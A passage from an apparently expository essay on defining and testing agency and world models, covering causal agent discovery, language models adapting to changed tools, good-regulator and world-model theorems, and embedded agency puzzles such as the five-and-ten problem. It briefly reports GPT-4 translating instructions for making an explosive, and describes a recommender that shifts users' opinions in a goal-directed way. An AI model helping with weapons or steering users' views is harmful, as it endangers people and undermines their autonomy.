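2. Check that each object-level variable has exactly one mechanism pointing to it. If not, stop, because the variables don't fit the framework.
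3. For each arrow between mechanisms, cut off the effects of the object-level variable whose mechanism is at the tail. If the mechanism at the head still responds, mark the arrow as terminal.
4. Then cut off the effects of the object-level variable whose mechanism is at the head. If its mechanism still responds, remove the mark.

Algorithm 2 uses the terminal arrows to find the agents. It labels the object-level variable at the head of each terminal arrow a decision, the one at the tail a utility, and everything else chance. It then assigns decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them. For the mouse, it correctly labels the choice a decision, the cheese a utility and the position chance.

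Even this small example has six variables, which makes 30 ordered pairs to test, each under many settings of the other four variables. Kenton and colleagues therefore think automating the method is most promising where experiments are easy to run, such as in software simulations.

The method can also find several agents in one machine. Some reinforcement-learning systems have an *actor*, which picks actions, and a *critic*, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. The method treats these as two agents. The actor tries to get a high score from the critic, and the critic tries to predict the reward accurately. But if the modeller leaves the critic out of the graph, the method finds a single agent pursuing reward.

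### What the theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that running the two algorithms in turn gives the correct graph of decisions, goals and agents, if five assumptions hold:

- Each agent's decisions and goals form one connected group, separate from the groups of other agents, and every decision can affect something its agent values.
- After any mechanism intervention, every agent plays a *best response*, which means that it picks the policy with the highest expected utility given the policies of the others. To do this, agents must be aware of the change.
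- Agents break ties in a fixed way, so they don't switch between equally good policies for no reason.
- Only decisions have terminal arrows pointing to their mechanisms.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend in any way on the variables that directly influence it.

The theorem depends heavily on the fourth assumption, which rules out anything that responds as a decision would without being one. It therefore shows that experiments can pick out the decisions in a system of ideal decision-makers whose surroundings don't adapt in the same way, not that everything that adapts is an agent. Without these assumptions, Algorithm 2 can still find decisions, but it may give false positives. *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) accordingly says that the method works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

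Breaking the first assumption also causes errors. If a human and a robot share exactly the same goal, Algorithm 2 treats them as one agent. It can also miss an agent. Suppose Red's action affects only what Blue values, and Blue's action affects only what Red values. Red's policy can still benefit Red by influencing Blue's policy, but the algorithm labels Red's action as a chance variable.

The awareness condition is less demanding than it sounds, because "aware" here only means that information about the change can reach the system's policy. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the mouse could become aware of a change through repeated trials. An appendix shows how this works for a program that repeatedly chooses between slot machines. The payout rate influences the payout in the first round, which influences the program's policy in the second. Leaving the first round out of the graph gives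 an arrow directly from the payout rate to the policy. A simple rule for learning from wins and losses is enough to produce this arrow.

### Rocks, thermostats and frozen policies

Suppose a rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. If you widened the pipe, the rock wouldn't grow to keep blocking it, so it isn't an agent. Kenton and colleagues use this case to argue against Orseau and colleagues' proposal, which identifies agents by how briefly a goal describes their behaviour. "It blocks the pipe" briefly and accurately describes what the rock does. We can distinguish the rock from a plumber who chose to block the pipe only by asking what each would do if the pipe were different.

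Suppose a thermostat turns on a heater when the room is cold, and someone replaces the heater with a cooler. The thermostat will now turn on the cooler when the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so the cooler stays on. The thermostat can adjust to an open window, because that changes the temperature it reads, but not to a change in what its own switch does. Kenton and colleagues therefore don't count it as an agent, although *Feedback is central to agency* does. But the designers would have wired the thermostat differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt, and Kenton and colleagues count this larger system as an agent.

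They say the same of most policies learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Suppose an artificial mouse learned to go right for cheese before its training ended. If the cheese moves to the left, the frozen policy will still send the mouse right, but retraining would teach it to go left. So the training process is an agent, but the policy it produces generally isn't.

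There are exceptions, since a frozen policy can respond to whatever it observes. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) discusses two programs that learned to play CoinRun, a video game about collecting a coin. One had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right, and when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it carried on to the end of the level. The other had trained with coins in many places and went for the coin wherever it was. Varied training had produced a policy that could use what was on the screen, so it did not need retraining for each new position.

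Kenton and colleagues think that tests for goal-directed behaviour should often include the process that created the system, and they use a content recommender as an example. Researchers had suggested rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. But if developers build the user model from past clicks, a change in how people's opinions respond to recommendations would change the clicks, then the model's predictions, and finally the recommender's policy. By this test, the recommender influences opinions in a goal-directed way, which someone who examined only the finished policy could miss.

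Including the creation process makes the result depend on which variables the modeller chooses, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. In one of their examples, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, someone builds it, and its readings are correct or incorrect. The blueprint is the decision if the graph includes it; otherwise, the thermometer itself counts as a decision aimed at correct readings. They don't find this unreasonable, because somebody did decide to make that kind of thermometer, but the result doesn't mean that the thermometer decides anything.

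MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, criticise the method because someone has to label the mechanisms by hand and it gives only a yes-or-no answer. They instead measure how much better you can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a certain goal, with some degree of competence, than by assuming it chooses at random. Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right. It scores 0.19 nats if it heads for the cheese 80% of the time, and 0.69 if it always does. A system that can't affect the goal scores 0. The measure depends on how a policy behaves in a given environment, so a frozen policy that always finds the cheese would get the maximum score, even if it would fail as soon as its actions had different effects.

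### A language model whose tool has changed

*Discovering Agents* doesn't discuss language models, so applying its test to one requires going beyond the paper. Suppose a model manages a to-do list through a tool that accepts priorities from 1 to 4, and it has been giving urgent tasks a 1. It then receives a message that 4 now means most urgent, and it gives the next urgent task a 4. Its weights, the numbers set by training, haven't changed. Has the model adapted its policy?

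Whether the policy has changed depends on what counts as the policy. The complete mapping from input text to output text hasn't changed, because the message was one more input, like a lower temperature reading for a thermostat. But if the policy is the way the model handles requests for urgent tasks, it has changed without retraining. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) makes a similar distinction between executing a policy and generating one at runtime. In those terms, the fixed weights generate policies, and the way the model handles this to-do list is one of them.

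Counting the message as part of the test seems closer to the spirit of the definition. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because humans are easy to tell, in ordinary language, that their actions will have different consequences, and would usually adapt. The language model also adapts when told, whereas no message or temperature reading could make the thermostat reverse its switch. So the model passes the test for this kind of change without its training process.

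Ward and colleagues apply a related test to GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model from 2023. They tell the model that some outcome is already guaranteed and check whether its answer changes. When a user who thought they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this change as evidence that GPT-4's first answer was intended to get the user to seek help.

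But a sentence in a prompt can change several things at once. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Alternatively, naming it may have made GPT-4 put more weight on avoiding harm. In that case, the added sentence changed the model's goals rather than its beliefs about what its answer would do.

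Newer experiments change what tools do. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained one version of a small language model to use tools by imitating demonstrations and another by reinforcement learning. They then changed some of the tools' rules and updated the descriptions. For example, a tool that used to multiply a value by 0.5 might now multiply it by 0.1. The model trained by reinforcement learning was better at following the new rule, while the one trained by imitation more often fell back on the old one. When the researchers reversed the order in which tools depended on each other, both models did much worse and often behaved as if the old order still held, even though the documentation stated the new one.

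*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on small calendar, task and mail services. In some tests, the priority number that had meant "most urgent" changed to mean "least urgent". In others, the calendar renamed its "attendees" field "guests" and silently ignored the old name. When the documentation was complete, models new to a service succeeded on 88–100% of tasks, while models that had used it before the change succeeded on only 26–49%. The experienced models mostly repeated their earlier calls, even when the tool definition they were shown listed the new field. One model noticed that a field was missing from the definition but reasoned, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

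Announcing the update raised success only from 46% to 50%. Putting an instruction to check the documentation right next to the request raised it to 99%. When models made the outdated call and then looked at what the service had stored, they corrected the mistake in 94 of 97 runs. So the same model could adapt to the same change or fail to, depending on where the news appeared and whether the model checked its results. This makes a failed test hard to interpret, because a model may be able to use the information but overlook it.

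### Adapting without a self-model

A system can pass the test without a self-model of influence. The thermostat's designer represents what the switch does and works out how to wire it, so you would give any advice about the new cooler to the designer.

Training doesn't need a self-model either. A mouse could simply keep a running score of how often each direction has led to cheese, usually pick the one with the higher score, and occasionally try the other. If the ice changes, the scores gradually change too, and the mouse switches direction. It has no representation of ice, sliding or where the cheese is. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) describes *model-free* reinforcement learning, which works roughly like this, as a prime example of adaptive behaviour without an explicit internal model.

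A lookup table could adapt faster. Suppose a sign tells the mouse which of the four combinations of ice and cheese is in force. A mouse that followed the best choices in the table above would then adapt at once to any of them, even if someone else had worked out those choices. But such tables quickly become very large, and one covering 20 yes-or-no facts about the environment would need about a million rows. Adapting to a wide range of unfamiliar changes is therefore much better evidence of a self-model than adapting to two or three.

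Even a system that works out the answers might not identify itself as the actor. A language model could predict what a competent assistant would write after learning that 4 means urgent. If software acted on that prediction, the model would pass the test even if nothing in it represented the assistant as itself. Failing the test doesn't show that a system lacks a self-model, either. The machine from the previous section that picks its actions at random would never adapt, however well it modelled their effects.

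So the test detects sensitivity to the effects of actions, which is only part of what the self-model proposal requires.

In a later essay on agency and causality, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, including three of Kenton's co-authors, treat agency as acting *as if* trying to steer the world in some direction, so lacking a self-model wouldn't count against a system. They also say that adaptation comes in degrees and happens over different timescales. A person who notices the cold puts on a coat, while a species might evolve thicker fur. They borrow four levels from Dennett: *Darwinian* agents adapt by evolution, *Skinnerian* ones by experience, *Popperian* ones by planning, and *Gregorian* ones by learning from others. They suggest measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts, and to how many kinds of change.

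On this view, a thermostat and its designer together adapt over the time it takes to redesign a thermostat, and the thermostat alone doesn't adapt at all, so there's no need to choose between the two systems. Timing also helps with the question about self-models. If a system adapts on its first attempt after hearing about a change, before any practice or redesign, trial and error can't explain the adaptation.

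The essay puts language models on the Gregorian level because they can learn from a prompt and have learned a great deal from humans in pretraining. These differ for the purposes of the test because learning in pretraining changes the weights and so belongs to the training process, whereas the finished model can learn from a prompt on its own. The essay also mentions a forthcoming result that an agent must have a causal model to adapt. Given that result, passing the test would be evidence about what is inside the system as well as about its behaviour.

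## Must a capable agent contain a model of what its actions do?

The best-known argument that good performance requires an internal model comes from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and feedback. In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem in a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps part of the world within bounds, as the greenhouse controller does with the temperature. If the title were accurate, we could conclude from a controller's good performance that it had a model.

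### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby's regulator is meant to minimise the *entropy* of an outcome, which measures how spread out its possible values are. Their proof establishes less than their paper's title states. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) points out that the proof shows only that one of the best possible regulators gives a fixed response to each state of the system. Conant and Ashby call this mapping from states to responses a model, but the response can be the same for every state. For example, a clamp that locks a wheel keeps its speed at zero whatever is pushing it, so "always clamp" is a perfect policy for steadying the wheel even though it contains no information about the wheel.

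The theorem also leaves out some good regulators. A controller that tosses a coin between two equally good responses does as well as one that always picks the same response, but the proof covers only regulators that aren't "unnecessarily complex", in Conant and Ashby's phrase (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025, *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*). According to *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), the proof also relies on premises very unlikely to hold in real settings.

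### Learning causes by adapting

Newer theorems start from stronger evidence than success at one task. Richens and Everitt consider an agent that does well across many versions of its environment, each altered by an intervention or a random mixture of interventions. They measure performance by *regret*, the gap in expected utility between the best policy and the agent's. The agent knows which alteration is in force but can't retrain. For almost all decision problems of the kind they study, an observer can reconstruct a causal model of the environment from the agent's choices. The model is exact if the agent has no regret, and for small regret its errors grow in proportion to the regret.

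In the umbrella example, with the utilities given earlier, the walker should take an umbrella whenever the probability of rain is above 0.5. Suppose an experimenter guarantees dry weather on a random fraction of days and tells the walker the fraction. If the natural probability of rain is 0.6, an optimal walker starts leaving the umbrella at home once the fraction passes 1/6, because 5/6 × 0.6 = 0.5. An observer who knows the walker's utilities and sees the switch at 1/6 can calculate that the natural probability of rain is 0.6.

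The theorem covers only tasks where the decision doesn't affect the environment, just as taking an umbrella doesn't change the weather. It therefore applies to the greenhouse forecaster but not to the controller. The observer recovers a model of how the rest of the world works, which need not include the effects of the agent's actions. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) report in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment.

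### Choosing between bets

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) deal with actions directly in *General agents contain world models*. They vary the agent's goals and keep the environment fixed. A *goal-conditioned agent* is a policy that chooses an action based on a goal and everything that has happened so far. Goals can be sequences, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or choices between sequences, such as "repair the machine, or find an engineer and report it". The *depth* of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

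The agent's *failure rate* δ limits how far it can fall short of the best possible policy. If the best policy would achieve a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with a failure rate of 0.25 must achieve it with probability at least 0.6. The theorem assumes a finite environment with fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. The agent must have at least two actions and must not choose at random. If its failure rate is at most δ for every goal up to depth n, an observer can estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

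|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

To get the estimate, the observer offers the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose the robot from the first section is on a slippery floor, where its command to move left works with probability 0.8, which the observer doesn't know. The observer gives the robot the goal of either beeping and then having the command work *at most* k times in ten attempts, or flashing a light and then having it work *more than* k times. The robot can always return to its starting place for another attempt, so its chance of winning each bet depends only on how reliable the command is.

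| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.88 | more than k |
| 7 | 0.32 | 0.68 | more than k |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.38 | at most k |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.11 | at most k |

An optimal robot flashes its light for every k up to 7 and beeps from 8 upwards. The observer divides the switching point by the number of attempts and gets 0.8. The exact match is partly luck, since the robot would switch at the same point if the true probability were anywhere between about 0.74 and 0.84. All the information comes from the robot's first action, so the observer doesn't need to watch any of the attempts. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives a full set of transition probabilities.

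A less competent robot's switching point is less precise. A robot with a failure rate of 0.4 only has to achieve 60% of the best possible chance of success, so at k = 8 it could choose the option with a 0.38 chance over the one with 0.62. It would then switch at 9, and the observer would estimate 0.9. More attempts reduce the error. For an optimal robot, the general bound on the error is 0.13 with ten attempts and about 0.013 with a thousand. Even with a failure rate of 0.9, the bound at a thousand attempts is 0.04. A robot therefore needs fairly accurate information about its command to have any guaranteed success at such long goals.

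Short goals require much less. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal about the next state even if its policy reveals nothing about the size of the transition probabilities. A robot whose goal is to move one square left needs to know which command is most likely to get it there, but not how likely that command is to work. Agents with longer goals can still ignore rare events, since treating a probability of one in a thousand as zero may hardly affect their success.

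### How much competence the result needs

No realistic agent is likely to have a low failure rate for every goal. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers policies that choose actions from the current state and goal alone. It proves that if such a policy isn't optimal, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, for which its failure rate is higher. The paper also argues that agents often succeed even when their model of things irrelevant to the task is completely wrong. For example, a web-shopping agent may need to log in correctly but never use most of the site.

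This is less damaging to the theorem than it might seem, because the proof requires good performance only on the bets. Richens and colleagues also tested what happens when the assumption fails. They trained agents on records of random behaviour in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and every agent failed completely on some goals. A simplified version of the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered deeper goals.

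Lu and colleagues instead give a separate guarantee for each transition, based only on goals that test that transition. One part of their error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but another depends on the failure rate and doesn't shrink with longer goals. Their certifying algorithm also takes the true probability as an input, so it can only check an agent in an environment that is already understood.

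*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the limit on every goal with a limit on average regret across the bets, and allows the agent to choose at random. If choosing an action amounts to an intervention, the recovered probabilities are approximately P(next state | state, do(action)). They don't determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. For example, if the robot tries to go left and slips, they don't determine whether its other command would have worked at that moment.

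These models may also leave out causal relations between things that happen at the same time. Suppose the state includes air pressure and a barometer reading. An agent with many goals needs to know how both change after each of its actions, but not necessarily which one drives the other. An agent needs to know that too if it must cope with someone forcing the barometer down. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

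### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) also allows random policies, provided the failure rate is below one half. At one half, an agent could choose between every pair of bets by tossing a coin and reveal nothing. Cifuentes shows that simpler bets, such as "succeed r times running or fail s times running", are enough for agents that don't choose at random.

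More surprisingly, the method also works for agents that can't see the full state, even if every state looks the same to them. In that case, a robot's best plan is to choose its first action carefully and then move at random until it has made the required attempts. It can achieve the goal without knowing that it has, but its first action still shows whether it treats success as likely.

Nayebi, however, argues that low regret doesn't guarantee that the underlying dynamics can be recovered when states are hidden, because different dynamics can produce the same observable behaviour. This is compatible with Cifuentes's result because the two use different goals. Cifuentes's goals concern the true states, including those the agent can't observe. Cifuentes acknowledges that if the goals concerned only observations, a blind robot could be optimal without knowing anything about the world. Nayebi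 uses tests that concern only observations, and concludes that the agent's memory must distinguish between past experiences that call for clearly different predictions.

Yamin and colleagues also place the necessary knowledge in memory. Their agent knows its goal, but nobody tells it which of several environments it is in. For example, a robot might be in either of two buildings with identical-looking junctions, where the exit is to the left in one and to the right in the other. If the robot does nearly as well as possible in both, its memory when it reaches the junction must usually differ between them. Yamin and colleagues calculate that if the robot's shortfall in each building is a tenth of what it would expect from always turning the wrong way, the two distributions of memory states must differ by at least 0.8, on a scale where 1 means that they don't overlap at all.

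This requires only enough memory to tell the buildings apart, which could be a single bit. A second theorem by Yamin and colleagues recovers approximate transition probabilities from memory, but it assumes that the memory can already predict how well each action would do at a family of one-step test goals. Those predictions are averages over possible next states, so the assumption already contains much of the conclusion. Good performance at the original tasks doesn't guarantee that the assumption holds.

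### What the recovered model leaves out

The probabilities P(next state | state, action) are an action-effect model, which is one component of a self-model of influence. A system can have this component without identifying itself as the actor. Suppose a woman answers what she takes to be exam questions about a robot, and a program secretly sends her answers to the robot's motors. If she chooses the right bets, she and the program together meet the conditions of the theorem, although she doesn't know she is moving the robot.

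The recovered model covers only some of the ways the world can affect the agent. If the state includes the robot's position and battery charge, the model predicts changes to those. But this set-up doesn't include the agent's policy in the environment, so the transition probabilities can't describe an event that changes how the robot chooses. This omission matters when the agent is part of the world it models.

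The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses a model when it acts. For the ten-attempt bets, the robot could look up its action in a table with eleven entries, flashing its light for k from 0 to 7 and beeping for k from 8 to 10. An observer would recover 0.8 from this robot too, although only the person who wrote the table calculated with that number. Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They prove that the policy encodes a model, but they don't claim that the agent uses one to plan.

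Like the mouse's lookup table, this one would soon become too large, because the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. A very general agent therefore probably uses something more compact, but the proof doesn't show this. The method can also miss a model that the agent uses, because the agent may know exactly how its actions work and still plan too badly to choose the right bets.

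Looking inside a system gives better evidence that it uses a model. Richens and Everitt discuss a language model that other researchers trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The language model developed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered that representation, its predictions changed to fit the altered board. Richens and colleagues warn that inferring a world model from this kind of consistency risks circular reasoning, because behaving consistently under such changes may already presuppose a causal model. The warning applies more to a proof that assumes consistency than to an experiment like this one, where the predictions could have stayed the same.

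### Braitenberg vehicles

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, observes that people use "world model" so loosely that even a policy can count as containing one implicitly. Simple robots called Braitenberg vehicles are a good test of how far to stretch the term. One version has two light sensors and two driven wheels, with each sensor wired to the wheel on the opposite side. Light on the left speeds up the right wheel, which turns the vehicle left, towards the light. The vehicle appears to seek the light, but only two wires connect its sensors to its wheels, and nothing in it calculates what turning would achieve.

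Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, treat these vehicles as counterexamples to the good regulator theorem. In their view, the apparent goal comes from an observer's interpretation and not from a model inside the vehicle. Virgo and colleagues had already proved a theorem that covers such cases and makes the observer's role explicit. Whenever a system can keep things within acceptable bounds, an observer can consistently treat it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them from its sensors. To find these beliefs, the observer picks a set of acceptable pairs, each made up of a system state and an environment state, that the system and environment never leave once they are in it. When the system is in a particular state, the observer attributes to it the belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with that state in the set.

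By this standard even a doorstop has a model. Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial, since the doorstop has only one internal state and its attributed belief never changes. A detective who rules out suspects one by one is at the other extreme. A Braitenberg vehicle falls somewhere in between. An observer might say that the vehicle believes the light is on its left whenever its left sensor receives more light than its right, and this belief would change as the vehicle moved.

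The method of Richens and colleagues is harder to satisfy. The vehicle doesn't accept goals, so an observer can't offer it a choice of bets and recover probabilities from its choices. An agent that does accept goals constrains the observer much more. The observer still decides what counts as a state or an action, but the robot's bets give a probability of 0.8 even if the observer hoped to find 0.3. In that sense the recovered model is a fact about the robot's policy, even if the robot only looks up its actions in a table.

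Whether the system *uses* a model depends on how it chooses its actions. If someone swaps the wires to the vehicle's two motors, it will turn away from the light until someone swaps them back. A robot that plans with a stored estimate of what each command does can correct that estimate once and then choose better routes to every destination the error affected.

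## What happens when an agent has to include itself in its model of the world?

The theorem about choosing between bets treats the slippery floor and the robot's battery as part of the environment, but not the robot's way of choosing. Real robots and people are part of the world they try to predict. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why this matters by comparing two characters, Alexei and Emmy.

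### Alexei and Emmy

Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. The game is a function that turns a sequence of button presses into a sequence of pixels. Alexei may not know which game he is playing, but he can work out what every sequence of presses would do in every game it might be. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game.

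Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. The parts of her that make decisions are made of the same stuff as everything else, so the world can damage them, alter them or contain copies of them. Demski and Garrabrant call Alexei a *dualistic* agent and Emmy an *embedded* one.

The formal version of Alexei is AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so a program that is ten bits shorter gets 1,024 times the weight. It discards programs that don't fit what it has observed. Slightly simplified, it then picks the action a that maximises

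Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) R(q, a), summed over the remaining programs q,

where R(q, a) is the total reward that q would produce after action a, with AIXI choosing its later actions by the same rule. Each program takes actions as inputs, so R(q, a) has a value even for actions that AIXI will never take. None of these programs has AIXI inside it. None of them could, because no computer program can compute what AIXI does.

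Emmy has no ready-made function like R. Her action is one more fact about her world, and she takes only one. A complete history of that world would include her action and its results, but not what would have happened if she had acted differently. To work that out, she has to decide which part of the world counts as her choice and what to hold fixed while she imagines changing it.

Emmy can't hold a complete model of herself either. A fully detailed model of her world would have to include all of her, including the memory that stores the model. It would need to be at least as big as she is, with no room left for anything else. She can store a summary, and a program can even contain its own source code, but working out what that code will do can take as long as running it.

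This causes trouble for standard Bayesian reasoning, which starts with a list of possible worlds and rules them out as evidence comes in. If the true world is too big to be on Emmy's list, she may still predict fairly well, but Demski and Garrabrant warn that her probabilities may be badly calibrated and she may get the causal structure wrong. The second problem is especially serious for a system that needs to know what its actions cause.

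### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It should obviously take the $10. But if it knows itself well enough to be certain that it will, its probability of taking the $5 is zero, and the usual formula for a conditional probability breaks down:

P(outcome | take $5) = P(outcome and take $5) / P(take $5) = 0/0.

This agent at least ends up with the right bill. Demski and Garrabrant also describe a program that takes the wrong one. It knows its own source code and knows that it will receive whichever bill it takes. It follows these instructions:

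1. Spend a long time looking for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If you find a proof in which x is greater than y, take the $5.
3. Otherwise, take the $10.

This is less safe than it looks. The $10 is worth more, but in formal logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. So if the program doesn't take the $10, the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true.

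Let S be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". The program goes wrong as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of S. With enough time, the program will find it and take the $5, because 5 is greater than 0.
2. In that case S is true. Its first half is true because the $5 bill is worth $5, and its second half is true because the program doesn't take the $10.
3. So if S is provable, S is true. The program can prove this by examining its own code.
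4. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, states that if you can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", you can prove S itself. So there is a proof of S.
5. The program finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. Every step is valid and S is true, but the second half of S has nothing to do with what the $10 is worth. It is true only because the program takes the $5, which it does because it has proved S.

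Searching longer doesn't help, since it only makes the program more likely to find the spurious proof. A different program might look for short proofs first and act on whatever it proved about the two bills. It would take the $10 here, because the true values are easy to prove. But if someone rewrote the payment rule as a complicated program with the same results, the spurious proof could be the shortest.

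Making the agent less certain about itself doesn't reliably help either. A robot might always turn left at a junction and think it would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It then expects turning right to go badly, because a damaged robot would do harmful things. The probability of a bad outcome conditional on turning right is now well defined and may even be accurate, but the robot can't use it to judge whether the right-hand path is better.

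Another remedy, called *epsilon-exploration*, is to make the agent occasionally try each action at random, at times it can't predict. This would soon teach the agent what a $10 bill is worth, but it shows only what happens when the agent acts unpredictably. Suppose a robot applies for a job as a security guard and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer might overlook a small chance of a random theft, but wouldn't hire a robot that steals as a matter of policy. A robot that learned about stealing only from its random thefts could therefore conclude that stealing is profitable.

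These problems look easy from outside because we treat the agent as something we can swap while everything else stays the same. We describe the table with the two bills, try different programs in the agent's place and see which gets the most money. Emmy has to separate herself from the rest of the world while she is inside it.

Accurate self-prediction can therefore make it hard for an agent to answer "what if I did otherwise?". Once an agent is certain what it will do, its beliefs may no longer constrain what it expects from the alternatives. People manage to take the $10 even when they know they will, and Demski and Garrabrant conclude that we don't yet understand how. Besides being accurate about the agent and the world, a self-model of influence needs a way to set aside what the agent knows about its upcoming choice.

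### Can you give odds on your own decision?

Some philosophers think that people deciding what to do should have no probabilities for their options. Wolfgang Spohn wrote in 1977 that probably anyone would find it absurd to have "subjective probabilities for things which are under his control". Isaac Levi called this idea "deliberation crowds out prediction".

Levi (2007) uses a betting argument in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* to conclude that you shouldn't assign probabilities to your options while you are deciding between them. Suppose you are choosing between red and white wine and prefer red, and someone offers you a bet that pays 10 units of utility if you choose red. You should be willing to pay any price up to 10, because you can take the bet, choose red and be sure of winning. If your betting odds express your probabilities, you are already certain that you will choose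 red. White is then no longer a serious possibility for you, so you have only one option left. The same reasoning applies whenever you prefer one option, so a theory of rational choice would never have anything to rule out.

Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, objects that you might be willing to take the bet and choose red together without being willing to take the bet on its own. If you had any doubt that you would then choose red, you might not want to pay for the bet. Levi replies that "take the bet and choose red" is one of your options, and that something is an option for you only if you are sure that choosing it would bring it about.

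Levi's conclusion is milder than the slogan suggests, because he accepts that someone can assign probabilities to their own options without contradicting themselves, as long as they don't treat those probabilities as betting odds. He and Spohn think such probabilities are useless for deciding.

In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek disagrees with Spohn and argues that people can assign probabilities to their own choices while deliberating. People who are deciding are uncertain about what they will do, he points out, and probability is our best theory of uncertainty. If you are torn between two job offers and one university raises its salary by $10,000, it seems natural to think you have become more likely to accept that offer. On Levi's view, your probability for ordering red wine tonight should vanish when you start deliberating and reappear when you finish, even though you may have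 learned nothing relevant at either point.

In another of Hájek's examples, you know an agent's options, preferences and habits, and you have worked out how likely each choice is. You then discover that the agent is you. It would be odd if this discovery meant you no longer had any of those probabilities. A ban on having probabilities for your own choices would also extend to other people's choices. If you believe your twin will choose whatever you choose, you can't have a probability for the twin's choice without having one for your own.

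According to Liu and Price, James Joyce and Rabinowicz also reject Levi's thesis or think the case for it is weak. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the more modest claim that a free agent's choice won't always be predictable, even to someone who knows everything about the agent and its situation, and even if the agent doesn't choose at random. A simple example is someone determined to do the opposite of whatever they are told they will do, since nobody can tell them an accurate prediction.

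An agent can choose well without forecasting its present choice, because the expected utility formulas use the probability of each outcome given an act, not the probability of the act itself. This supports Levi's point that the forecast isn't needed, but Hájek seems right that having one needn't be harmful. Hájek also denies that a conditional probability has to be a ratio. If it doesn't, P(outcome | take $5) can have a value even when the agent is certain not to take the $5, which would avoid dividing by zero. But the robot at the junction shows that a well-defined conditional probability can still be a poor guide to action.

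### Universes that contain the agent

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, give a mathematical account of agents that include themselves in their beliefs. AIXI considers possible environments, whereas these *embedded Bayesian agents* consider possible *universes*. A universe generates both the agent's actions and its *percepts*, which are its observations and rewards. The agent gives each universe a probability, and the weighted average of all the universes yields two predictions:

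- P(next action | history), which Meulemans and colleagues call the self-model; and
- P(next percept | history, next action), which they call the environment model.

The "self-model" predicts the agent's actions but not their effects. The environment model predicts those effects, so it contains most of what matters for a self-model of influence.

The agent learns about its universe from its own actions as well as from its percepts. For example, suppose a robot is about to play a game with another robot of the same make. They can't communicate, and each must cooperate or defect. The first robot thinks it might be in any of four universes:

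| First robot | Second robot | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | 0.4 |
| defects | defects | 0.4 |
| cooperates | defects | 0.1 |
| defects | cooperates | 0.1 |

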